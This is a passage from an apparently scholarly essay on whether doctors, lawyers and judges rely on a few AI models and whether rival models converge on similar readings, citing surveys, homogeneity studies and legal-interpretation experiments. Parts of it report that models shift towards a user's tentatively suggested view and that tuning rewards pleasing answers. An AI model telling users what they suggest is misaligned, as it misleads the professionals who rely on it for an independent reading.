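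Spichak reports that many hospitals are introducing assistants built on general-purpose models. Suppose two doctors ask whether an 85-year-old who once had a stomach bleed should take a blood thinner. One uses the hospital's chatbot and the other uses ChatGPT. If both run on the same model, any tendency it has to overstate the risk of bleeding could affect both answers, even though a survey would count the doctors as users of different tools.

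Two professionals using the same product may get answers from different models. OpenEvidence, for example, introduced three new models for clinicians in September 2026 (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). A product can also send short questions to one model and long ones to another without telling the user.

Products that use different models can still give the same answer if they retrieve the same document. If two products both find the leading guideline on blood thinners, both will probably repeat its advice. In law, competing databases hold largely the same court decisions but different commentary. If the AI tools on Lexis and Westlaw each search only their own company's treatises, a lawyer using one may get Nimmer's view of a copyright question and a lawyer using the other may get Patry's, even if both tools run on the same model.

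Licences can set a product apart in the same way. A separate review, also called *OpenEvidence*, reports founder Daniel Nadler's claim that the company trained its system only on sources it could lawfully use. These were at first free US government material, and later also licensed journals, including the New England Journal of Medicine. MedBound Times lists further partners, including JAMA, the Cochrane Library, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, and a network of cancer centres that writes treatment guidelines. A competitor without these licences may have only the abstract of a trial that OpenEvidence has in full, and so may miss a warning about patients over 80. The licences make OpenEvidence's answers less like those of other products, but they also give its hundreds of thousands of users a common set of sources.

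Professionals already shared some sources before AI. Cancer doctors, for example, followed the same guidelines, so if a model accurately repeats a guideline to two of them, their agreement comes from the guideline. The model adds its own interpretation when it chooses between conflicting guidelines or applies one to a patient it wasn't written for.

Some evidence suggests that doctors can tell the products apart. Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone had doctors rate answers to 100 real clinical questions without knowing which system wrote each one. Spichak reports that general-purpose models did better than OpenEvidence and the AI tool of UpToDate, a widely used clinical reference. A later study, in which OpenEvidence helped collect the data and paid the doctors who judged the answers, found the reverse. Both studies measured quality, though, and one answer can be clearer or more complete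 than another while recommending the same drug.

### Looking something up and deciding what it means

Most of the use that researchers have measured is for finding, summarising or drafting, and only a small part is plainly for deciding what a disputed text means. In the federal survey, 30 per cent of judges said they used AI for legal research and 15.5 per cent for reviewing documents. Five judges (4.5 per cent) used it to inform decisions, two used it to make decisions, and two used it to draft documents for filing in a case, such as orders and opinions.

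However, "legal research" can mean searching for cases, as when a judge asks for every decision on late complaints about seed. It can also mean getting an interpretation, as when a judge asks whether six weeks is a reasonable time and reads the answer before opening any cases. One respondent used AI "as a tool, like a treatise, before beginning legal research", and another sometimes suggested it to staff for "a first cut at the answer". Others allowed AI to find cases but not to reason about them. The share of responding judges who get interpretations from AI is therefore at least about one in twenty and could be as high as one in three. A few judges, such as Newsom, have said in their opinions that they asked a chatbot what a word means.

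The evidence on lawyers has a similar gap. Legal research was the most common use of AI in the Texas survey, reported by 53 per cent of AI users, or about a third of all respondents, but the published results do not separate finding an authority from asking what it means. A model's interpretation can also reach a judge who never uses an AI tool, because a lawyer may present it in a brief as their own argument.

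The medical records are more relevant, since about half of the queries to OpenEvidence concerned clinical decisions. But that category can include settled questions, such as the standard dose of an antibiotic, as well as contested ones, such as the choice about the blood thinner. In the AMA survey, 17 per cent of doctors used AI to assist with diagnosis, less than half the share who used it for summaries. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple questions such as a drug dose and takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model. If many doctors do the same, some contested questions are missing from OpenEvidence's records because they go to the models that lawyers also use.

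### How concentrated reliance is

One measure of concentration is the chance that two professionals, picked at random, both use the same leading product. If 39 per cent of Texas attorneys use ChatGPT, and one lawyer's choice doesn't affect another's, that chance is 0.39 × 0.39, or about 15 per cent. The chance is much the same that two doctors both use OpenEvidence, based on the company's 40 per cent estimate, or that two federal judges have both ever used Westlaw's AI. The chance that two judges both use it at least weekly is below 2 per cent.

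These figures fall far short of a whole profession consulting one source. They probably understate the overlap in the models professionals use, because products with different names can run on the same model, and the surveys did not ask which model each product used. The companies that make the models are also moving into professional products. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* mentions growing interest in legal tools from Anthropic and Microsoft.

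Medicine is the closest to using a single product, since about half of US doctors have tried OpenEvidence, far more than have tried any other specialist tool in these studies. Lawyers who use AI mostly use ChatGPT, often alongside a legal database. Judges favour Thomson Reuters tools but mostly use them only occasionally. So the first step in the argument, that professionals consult a small number of models, already holds for much everyday research in medicine and legal practice. It is much less certain for contested questions, because no one has counted how many such questions professionals put to a model.

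## Why models from different companies answer alike

Two lawyers who use different products can still end up with the same reading if the models behind those products answer alike. On many kinds of question, these models agree far more than human writers do, even though rival companies build them separately. Researchers have partly traced the reasons, but it is harder to establish how much of the agreement is surprising.

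### Where the similarity comes from

Different companies train their models on much the same text, because they all draw on the public web and published court decisions. If most articles on a disputed clause favour one reading, any model trained on them will tend to favour it too.

Some of the shared preference exists before a company trains its model to answer questions. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 finished models prompts such as "Name a tree" and found the most popular answer in each of 96 categories. Parikh then tested base models, which have only learned to continue text, on about six popular answers per category. Each base model gave the finished models' most popular answer the highest probability in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. Word frequency doesn't explain this. "Potato" is a more common English word than "carrot",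 but only 4 of the 828 answers to "Name a vegetable" were "potato".

Preference tuning then favours answers that are already typical. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace much of the loss of variety to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long known that people like what is familiar, and the researchers found this "typicality bias" in the ratings that developers use for tuning. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour the answer to which an untuned model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the extra raters share this bias.

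Even a mild preference among raters for familiar answers can have a large effect. Take again the question on which published views divide 70 to 30, and suppose that an untuned model reproduces those shares. If the raters' bonus for familiarity grows with the logarithm of an answer's probability, standard tuning methods in effect raise each probability to a power greater than one and rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent. A power of two turns 70 to 30 into about 84 to 16, and a power of four turns it into 97 to 3. Companies that hire different raters would still push their models in the same direction, because the models began with similar probabilities.

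Preference tuning may not be the stage that matters most, though. Developers first do supervised fine-tuning, training the model on example questions paired with good answers. Some publish a copy of their model after each stage, so Parikh could test the copies in turn. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the answer most common among the 105 models 23 per cent of the time as a base model, 54 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 58 per cent after preference tuning. Part of the first increase comes from the model learning to answer a question. Longer answers show a different pattern. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, followed two families of open models through the same stages and found that preference tuning brought their answers closer together in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) adds that the same tuning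 method can reduce variety by more or less depending on the training data. The raters' bias is therefore a real cause, but nobody yet knows how much of the similarity it explains.

A developer can also train a model on answers that another model wrote, which is cheaper than paying people to write them. The new model acquires the old one's habits along with its knowledge, so if several companies train on answers from the same popular model, their models will resemble one another. Surprisingly few examples can pass on a habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's stock story, about a lighthouse and someone called Elias, to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

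The evidence that habits pass between companies in this way is weaker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company seems to have announced any link. Training on the same model's outputs would explain that, but so would a shared base model, and outsiders can't check. Two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built from the same base show that developers have some control over how uniform a model's answers are. The one whose later training included another DeepSeek model's outputs gave eight identical answers out of eight in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, compared with only 7 for the other.

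Unlike the other causes, retrieval can make answers more varied as well as more alike. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) found that models made a considerably wider range of claims when given web pages to draw on. The increase was larger when the pages about a country were more varied. But products that retrieve the same pages will still share the claims in them. The study drew every model's pages from the same search results, so it could not test whether products' answers would diverge if they used separate collections.

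### The same arguments in newspaper debates

Kim and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of human and machine argument. They collected 1,039 human essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a former New York Times feature in which invited writers answered the same question in about 350 words each. They added 448 longer essays from 61 forums in the Boston Review, a magazine that commissions replies to a lead article. Five models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax) then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. Another model identified each essay's main argument and rated how far each pair of arguments within a debate overlapped. Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs by hand, and each one's ratings matched the model's 93 per cent of the time on whether the overlap was substantial.

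Their main measure is the unique rate, the share of arguments that no other essay in the group substantially repeats. For example, five essays might discuss whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Essays A and B argue that the air would be cleaner, C argues that shops would lose customers, D that disabled people would be stranded, and E that the police couldn't enforce the ban. Three of the five arguments have no match, so the unique rate is 60 per cent.

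An essay is more likely to have a match in a larger group, so the researchers compare groups at the same sample size. In a sample of three, for example, essay A is unique unless B is also in the sample. Two of the other four essays can join A in six ways, and three of those include B, so A is unique half the time. The same goes for B, while C, D and E are always unique. The unique rate is the average of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which is 80 per cent. In general, an essay that matches d others in a group of n is unique in a sample of m with probability C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The unique rate is the average of these probabilities across the group.

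In the New York Times debates, 65.3 per cent of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of those from models given only the question. In a debate on whether Americans were too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued the same. Of the others, one argued that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, and another wrote about religious purification. The models repeated the same few arguments, and 77 per cent of their arguments overlapped with something a human writer in the same debate had argued.

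Two features of the comparison probably widen the gap. Each model wrote several essays per debate, but only one representative argument per model was counted, so arguments a model made only occasionally would be left out. Editors who invite five people to a debate also usually want five different views, so a random group of lawyers or doctors would probably repeat one another more than these writers did. Either feature seems unlikely to account for a difference as large as 65 to 3.

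The result also held in the Boston Review essays, where 78.6 per cent of human arguments were unique, against 18.4 per cent of the models'. The human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums. Models might have been repeating famous articles from their training data, so the researchers looked separately at the six most recent forums, which appeared after three of the models had finished training. There, 84.0 per cent of human arguments were unique, against 35.6 per cent of the models'. Six forums is a small sample, but repetition of training data evidently doesn't explain the pattern.

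The models' supporting reasons, which matter so much to later courts, were also more alike than people's. In the 16 debates where the researchers could compare human and model essays that made the same main argument, 41.0 per cent of the supporting points in the human essays were unique, against 9.1 per cent in the models'. People tended to cite specifics, such as the flood defences that failed in Hurricane Sandy, while the models more often referred to "research" in general or recommended a balanced framework.

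Users can get more varied answers by asking for them. When the researchers told each model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the unique rate rose to 45 per cent for GPT, 58 per cent for Claude and 82 per cent for Gemini, which was above the human rate. But many of the new arguments had no human counterpart, and each model typically recovered only 50 to 55 per cent of the distinct human arguments. Pooling all five models raised the recovery to 73.9 per cent. The pool included 98.1 per cent of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8 per cent of those that a single writer had made. A lawyer who prompts for alternatives will therefore probably get the well-known ones. The unusual argument that might persuade an appeal court is more likely to be missing, and she has no way of telling that it is.

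Giving the model a point of view helped even less. The researchers gave the model a description of a human writer's background, tone and main argument, and had it write as that person. When one model wrote as several different people who shared a main argument, only 18.4 per cent of its supporting points were unique.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether automated essay evaluators prefer common arguments. They used six evaluators, including two reward models, which are programs that developers train on human preferences and then use to tune other models. All six favoured essays with shared arguments over essays with unique ones, in roughly 59 to 75 per cent of debates, although one of the results for human essays could have been chance. When a person and a model had made the same argument, both reward models preferred the model's essay in every debate. These results fit the account of typicality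 bias, so a developer who tunes a new model with such evaluators is likely to make it even more conventional. They are not direct evidence of what human readers prefer.

### The range of claims and of single words

Wright and colleagues counted claims instead of arguments. They asked 27 models about each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, in 200 different ways, for example by requesting an essay or an explanation. They then sorted the roughly 70 million claims in the answers into groups with the same meaning.

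To measure variety they borrowed a formula that ecologists use for species. It gives the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the actual mixture. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If it makes one of them 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time, it scores only about 1.2, although all four still appear. (The score is e raised to the entropy of the mixture, a standard measure of how evenly it is spread.)

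The most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 on this scale, and the top 40 pages of a Google search averaged 3,110, so search was at least 18.7 per cent more varied than any of the models. The University of Copenhagen's news release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as 18.7 per cent less varied than Google, but on these figures it was about 16 per cent less varied. The gap was much larger for most other models. Larger models produced a narrower range of claims than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more. Variety had generally risen over three years of releases, which is evidence against predictions that it will keep shrinking.

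These figures measure the range of claims within each model and don't directly show that two models make the same claims. Some gap is also unsurprising, since forty web pages may have forty authors. A person who reads only the first search result sees one author's claims and may well learn less than a chatbot user. The risk appears across a whole profession, because people who search and click on different pages find different claims.

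Parikh's census compares models with one another about as simply as possible. The first version put 31 prompts to 44 models. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reports that 27 of the 44 answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries when asked to pick a word. The October 2026 version, with 105 models and 96 prompts, found much the same. "Serendipity" made up 46 per cent of answers to that prompt, "oak" 95 per cent of trees and "hammer" 95 per cent of tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of responses.

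Models that avoided the most common answer mostly chose the same second one. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 per cent of the answers were mustard. Even when the 44 models had to name an unusual fruit, 44 per cent of the answers were durian.

People also have favourites, so Parikh compared the models' answers with an older survey in which US students listed examples of various categories. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' first answers in 18 of 20 categories. Oak was the first tree listed by 31 per cent of students, and orange was the first fruit listed by 14 per cent, but orange appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. One exception was countries: two thirds of the students named the United States, while the models' answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and others. The students were similar in age and nationality, so a broader group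 would probably have varied more.

The census shows that models from more than twenty developers can give the same default answer where hundreds of others would have been equally good. Two answers clearly match if they name the same tree, which makes the census useful. The choice of tree has no practical consequences, though, and it is not a contested question like those lawyers and doctors face.

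### Shared mistakes

Agreement on a correct answer is weak evidence that models depend on the same sources, because any models that answer correctly will agree. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence, because two models that both guess wrong on a question with ten options will choose the same wrong option only about one time in nine.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another and found that pairs of models agreed substantially even when both were wrong. Models with shared characteristics agreed more. So did more accurate models, which suggests that better models will make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had answered incorrectly. If the models had guessed at random, the most popular wrong answer to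 each question would have attracted about 23 per cent of them. Its actual share ranged fairly evenly from about that level to 100 per cent.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model got 90.5 per cent right, so a judge who followed the majority of models, as Roman judges had to follow the majority of jurists, would have done worse than one who asked only the best model.

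### How much agreement to expect

A tempting wrong option on a multiple-choice test will fool people as well as models. So even shared mistakes don't prove that models are unusually alike, and researchers have to compare the rate of shared mistakes with the rate expected by chance.

The simplest baseline for agreement between two models uses only their accuracy. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, and one gets 80 right and the other 70. If their successes are unrelated, both should be right on about 56 questions (100 × 0.8 × 0.7) and both wrong on about 6 (100 × 0.2 × 0.3). If we count a match whenever both are right or both are wrong, they should match on about 62. If they match on 74, they seem to have 12 more matches than this baseline predicts.

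But suppose 50 of the questions were easy and both models got them all right, while on the 50 hard ones the first model got 30 right and the second 20. Unrelated models with those scores would match on all 50 easy questions and on 48 per cent of the hard ones (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), or 24 questions. That makes 74 matches in total, so the excess disappears. If the models had matched on 71, an apparent excess of nine would have become a shortfall of three.

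Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made this correction to data from the same two leaderboards that *Correlated Errors* used. They estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, and allowed for some wrong options being more tempting than others. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

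Jo and colleagues found that this evidence in the models' favour depends on which models are tested, because nobody knows in advance how difficult a question is and researchers have to estimate it from the answers. If ten nearly identical models all get the same 70 questions right and the same 30 wrong, the analysis will treat the 70 as very easy and the 30 as very hard, and difficulty will account for all of their agreement. If ten models of a different kind are added and get some of the 30 right and some of the 70 wrong, the questions will no longer look so extreme, and the first ten will agree more than difficulty can explain.

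When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed related. As other companies' models were added, the resemblance between OpenAI's models appeared. The researchers got the same result with simple income-predicting programs that they had built and knew to be similar. A study can therefore miss the similarity among models if all the models it tests are alike. One that tests only the leading commercial models may find little excess agreement for this reason.

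Making the null model more detailed does not solve the problem either. Jo and colleagues prove that a null model with enough adjustable features can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing one based on theory and checking several alternatives. They could not tell whether there was a monoculture on the leaderboard of mainly commercial models. On the other leaderboard, which had hundreds of openly available models, the models clustered more by who had made them than by what they were good at, and the researchers concluded that some monoculture exists there.

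Accuracy and difficulty don't apply directly to contested questions, so the relevant measure is how professionals divide. If 90 per cent of lawyers favour one reading, five lawyers answering independently will be unanimous about 59 per cent of the time, and unanimity among five models is not very surprising. If lawyers divide 60 to 40, five of them will be unanimous only about 9 per cent of the time, and models that are repeatedly unanimous on such questions need some other explanation. A test of models on contested questions is therefore hard to interpret unless people answer the same questions. Kim and colleagues and Parikh both compared models with people, which makes their findings harder to explain away, although invited essayists and American students are both unusual groups.

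### Similar meaning, different wording

Many studies of similarity rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent roughly what a text is about. Texts on the same subject get similar numbers even if they disagree. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues used embedding similarity to argue that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". They treated a similarity above 0.8 as convergence and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which hardly resemble each other.

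Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, applied a stricter null model. They compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the apparent convergence therefore came from the shared topic. Some of it remained, because pairs in the original paper by Jiang and colleagues passed that threshold two to three times as often. Jiang and colleagues had also reported that metaphors about time fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found many more kinds of metaphor, but 80.5 per cent of the answers still used a river.

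Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on 25 features and found that the models conveyed similar things in different words. On their scale, 1 means that two different models' answers are as similar as two answers from one model, and 0 means that they are no more similar than answers picked at random. Overall meaning scored 0.905 and the content of individual sentences 0.805, but overlap in exact wording scored only 0.341 and the way answers opened 0.115.

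This could mislead a careful professional. A doctor who asks two chatbots the blood thinner question may get a brisk list from one and three friendly paragraphs from the other, and think she has two independent opinions. Format and tone differ most between models and are what she will notice first, but they have little to do with whether the second answer adds anything to the first.

The trend over time is mixed. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five developers between 2024 and 2026. Each model's answers became more repetitive on most features, while the differences between models grew on most. The measures of meaning conflicted. The models' overall scores moved 10 per cent closer together, but the content of individual sentences moved almost 10 per cent further apart. If these trends continue, asking one model twice will add less and less, while asking a second model may add slightly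 more. But most of the models were small and openly available, and the leading commercial ones may behave differently. In Parikh's census, the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional from one release to the next, but several recent Claude models became less conventional.

### Which questions show convergence

Convergence is strongest where one answer is obvious. In Parikh's census, 99 per cent of the deserts named were the Sahara, but honesty, the most common virtue, made up only 23 per cent of the virtues. Models also converge strongly when given an open request for an essay, at least in their arguments. The models in Kim and colleagues' study did not all take the same side, but only 63.4 per cent of their essays took a strong position for or against, compared with 76.1 per cent of the human essays.

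Choices between two defensible actions look different. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used 50 clinical dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. Other physicians had checked the candidate cases and rejected more than half. Twenty-five US-based physicians and 12 models chose an option in every case. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each physician or model gave to four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm, and fairness to others. They used a regression in which the odds of picking an option depend on which values it serves or sacrifices.

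The models' priorities differed considerably, and most fell within the range of the physicians'. This is the best evidence that models from different companies need not agree on contested professional questions. But two models can weigh the four values differently and still make the same choice in most cases. The test also forced each model to choose, which ruled out the hedged middle position that all five models took on cleanliness.

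Each model was far more consistent than the physicians were as a group. A typical case divided the physicians about 18 to 7. The researchers put each case to each model ten times, and in 82 per cent of cases a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. Two physicians picked at random would agree on an 18-to-7 case about 60 per cent of the time, while two who followed the same model would nearly always agree. So for decisions of this kind, it matters a great deal whether a profession uses one model or several, though it seems to matter very little for the main argument of a short essay.

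The way a professional phrases a question can also change the answer. In *Low-Cost Assays*, Parikh tested 45 models on choices between two defensible options, such as whether to rent or buy a home. Adding "maybe?" to a suggestion made all 45 models more likely to agree with it than a neutral question did, by about 20 percentage points on average. Adding "right?" made some models more likely to agree and others less likely. Opposing lawyers who each tentatively suggest their own side's reading could therefore get opposite answers from the same model. This would preserve their disagreement, but only because the model agreed with what each lawyer suggested.

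Disputed legal texts partly resemble both groups of questions. A court often has to choose between two defensible readings, as the physicians did between two treatments. But a much-litigated phrase has also attracted a lot of commentary, which may supply the kind of typical answer that models converge on.

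## How models read disputed legal texts

In two cases, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots about the disputed words and published their answers. He did so in concurrences, in which a judge agrees with the result but adds his own views, so neither opinion settled what the words mean. The opinions started a debate about whether models can interpret legal texts at all. The experiments on both sides also give some idea of how often different users would get the same reading.

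### "Landscaping" and "physically restrained"

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a contractor had dug a pit in a family's garden, set a trampoline into it and finished the edge with wood. A girl allegedly hit her face on the wood, and the contractor's insurance covered him for "landscaping". Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, recount that Judge Newsom spent hours on the word and consulted dictionaries before trying ChatGPT. ChatGPT's definition included paths, fences and water features as well as plants. When he asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, it answered yes. Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave a similar definition but a less definite answer about the trampoline.

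The court decided the case on other grounds. Newsom wrote that he had at first thought the idea ludicrous and was now "a pretty firm 'maybe'". He thought a model works best as a kind of dictionary, which a judge can use to learn how people use a word but not to apply the word to particular facts. His own second question, however, had asked the model to apply a word to the facts of the case.

*United States v. Deleon*, decided later the same year, concerned a robber who pointed a gun at a shop cashier, took the money and left within about a minute. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a heavier sentence if the robber "physically restrained" anyone. The court held that he had, because its earlier decisions required that answer. Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, then asked Claude twice and got two slightly different answers. The difference unsettled him, so he put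 the question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each. The thirty answers varied in wording but shared a core meaning, restraint by bodily force or a physical object, which would seem to exclude a threat with a gun. He had reached the same reading using dictionaries.

Thirty answers from three companies' models matched, which suggests convergence, but the dictionaries matched too, and no group of people answered the question for comparison. Newsom also asked the models only for a definition. He didn't ask them whether a cashier who dares not move is restrained, which judges disagree about.

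### Answers that change with the wording

Critics first object that such answers are unstable. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's landscaping question 100 times. Waldon and colleagues report that 68 answers were a plain yes, 18 said the work could be landscaping though not in the traditional sense, and 14 attached conditions.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein ran Newsom's pair of questions 1,000 times on a version of GPT-3.5. With his wording, 12.4 per cent of the answers about the trampoline were yes, 7.8 per cent were no, and the rest were noncommittal. With a casual wording that began "whats landscaping mean?", 6.6 per cent were yes and 42.4 per cent were no. Chance differences in the model's own wording also affected its answers. When its definition happened to end with "or other elements" instead of "or other features", the ratio of yes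 to no answers to the next question was 71.4 per cent higher.

The three scholars also tested a dispute over a marriage contract, in which millions of dollars depended on whether the marriage had ended when the wife first filed for divorce or when she filed again years later. One OpenAI model rated "second" more than a hundred times as likely as "first", while a later OpenAI model rated "first" more than twice as likely as "second". When the researchers turned the question into a choice between options A and B, GPT-3.5 gave option A a probability of 91 per cent, regardless of which filing date it represented. A Claude 3 model did much the same. In a study that listed the options in only one order, this shared bias towards option A would have looked like two rival companies' models agreeing about the contract.

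Seemingly harmless additions to a prompt can have a similar effect. Waldon and colleagues asked a small open model, Ministral-8B, whether installing the trampoline was landscaping, and the model answered that it could be. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the model answered that it typically was not. They sampled one answer per wording and present the result as a demonstration of the risk, not a measure of how often it occurs.

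Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Prompting from the bench*. They gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes, such as whether a satnav damaged in a crash was a car "accessory". They asked about each dispute in nine formats, from "is he covered, yes or no?" to "do you disagree that he is not covered?". In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute, the verdict varied across the nine formats.

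This standard is severe because one stray answer in nine fails it, and the researchers acknowledge that the double negative is hard for people too. GPT-4, the only closed commercial model in the test, looks more consistent in the detailed results. It gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine formats for 125 of the 138 disputes, so two claims handlers who each asked it a straightforward question about the same dispute would usually have got the same answer. Some of the small models were consistent for a worse reason, since on the plain yes-or-no question two of them found all 138 claims covered and a third found none covered.

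Purushothama and colleagues compared models' answers with existing judgments from about thirty people on each dispute. How strongly GPT-4 leaned towards "covered" explained 60 per cent of the variation in how many people thought a claim was covered. The figure was 52 per cent for one large Llama model and less than 30 per cent for every other model. Even with the most favourable cut-off, GPT-4 predicted the majority view in only 83 per cent of disputes, while always answering "covered" would have been right in 61 per cent.

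In one case where GPT-4 differed from most people, a sculptor filled her bath with paint. The bath cracked, the paint ruined her walls, and her policy covered a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". Only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. If every claims handler relied on GPT-4, they would all interpret the policy in a way that most of their customers would not.

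Jonathan Choi tested wording differently, by generating 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes. He found that the models' answers depended considerably on the phrasing and the choice of model, and concluded that off-the-shelf models are unreliable judges. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, recalculated his numbers for GPT-4.1 and dispute this conclusion. By their account, the verdict changed in at most 3 per cent of the paraphrases for two of the disputes and in 2 to 9 per cent for a third. In the other two, the verdict was close to a coin toss. The result also depends on the method used to extract an answer from the model. For one dispute, one of Choi's two methods implies that at least 28 per cent of the verdicts changed, while the other implies at most 3.5 per cent.

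These designs measure different parts of the risk. Repeating or rewording a question shows whether two users of the same model would get the same reading, but researchers have to compare models to learn whether a profession that uses several would get more varied readings.

### A missing answer key

*Generative Misinterpretation* makes a deeper objection that would apply even to a perfectly stable model. Validating a method of interpretation requires comparing its results with correct ones, and "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". If there were, courts would use it. Researchers can check only whether a model's readings agree with other measures of meaning, such as dictionaries, surveys or judges' opinions, and any of these may be wrong. Newsom was reassured in *Snell* that ChatGPT's definition "squared with" his own impression, and *Generative Misinterpretation*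 asks what he would have done if it hadn't.

Newsom also trusted the models because they learn from an enormous range of writing, which he thought should make them reflect how ordinary people use words. Waldon and colleagues call this a myth, because a chatbot isn't built to survey its training text and report the results, and its later training rewards answers that please the user. Purushothama and colleagues think models more likely imitate what people have written about words, in dictionary definitions, textbooks and online arguments. If so, a model asked about "landscaping" partly repeats existing secondary sources, and several companies' models may agree because they learned from the same definitions.

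Without an answer key, it is harder to judge whether a common reading is right than to detect one. A researcher can count how often models agree on the trampoline without knowing whether it was landscaping. But that agreement can't then be used as proof that the reading is correct, and Newsom used his thirty answers in roughly that way.

### Hidden contract terms

Arbel and Hoffman, who in 2024 had proposed using models to interpret contracts, responded to the objection by creating a test with an answer key. They took three signed contracts from court files, hid one clause in each, and invented a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four answers.

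One contract was between a talent agency and a rapper. In the invented dispute, the rapper had to cancel a concert after a fall, and readers had to decide whether the agency still earned its commission. It did, because the hidden clause entitled the agency to commission even if the show never took place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. Careful readers could find hints elsewhere in the contract, such as a sentence saying that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission.

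The 465 members of the public who passed an attention check chose the right answer 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The 48 lawyers and judges scored 59 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Six models averaged 88 per cent. GLM 5.1 scored lowest, at 70 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 highest, at 100 per cent; the others were GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6. All six were much newer than the models in most of the critics' tests.

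The models also agreed with one another more often than people did. Most of that could be because they were right more often. Two independent readers who are each right 88 per cent of the time, and who spread their mistakes evenly over the three wrong answers, will give the same answer about 78 per cent of the time. At 55 per cent accuracy, that falls to about 37 per cent. The models' agreement is therefore weak evidence that they share a bias, but fairly good evidence that a profession using them would give more uniform answers.

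The hidden clauses show that a model's reading can sometimes be tested against the truth, but only because the parties agreed on a term and wrote it down. A statute that legislators left vague to win votes has no hidden clause to recover. Arbel and Hoffman accept that their test reveals little about gaps that parties left because they disagreed, or about questions that depend on fairness. They want courts to treat a model's prediction as evidence that the other side can contest, or to use it when the parties have agreed in advance by naming a model in the contract. They do not want it to replace the judge.

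### The pull towards the usual bargain

Much of the models' success came from general information about what contracts usually contain. When Arbel and Hoffman supplied only a contract's title and the dispute, the models still scored 68 per cent. For two of the three contracts, adding the text didn't improve accuracy. For the rapper's contract, which was less typical, accuracy without the text fell almost to chance.

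The researchers also rewrote each contract to favour the other side, so the right answer changed. Accuracy dropped from 88 to 60 per cent. The models' predictions changed with the new text, but often not enough, and the researchers call them "excessively obstinate".

A second experiment covered 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. The same six models recovered the hidden clause 87 per cent of the time. They did best on standard documents such as promissory notes, at 98 per cent, and worst on indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses, at 61 per cent. The researchers then had a model sort the clauses by whether they followed the usual market or legal rule. The six models were right 93.6 per cent of the time on clauses that followed the rule and 59.8 per cent on those that did not. These figures and the overall average imply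 that about 22 of the 119 clauses did not follow the rule.

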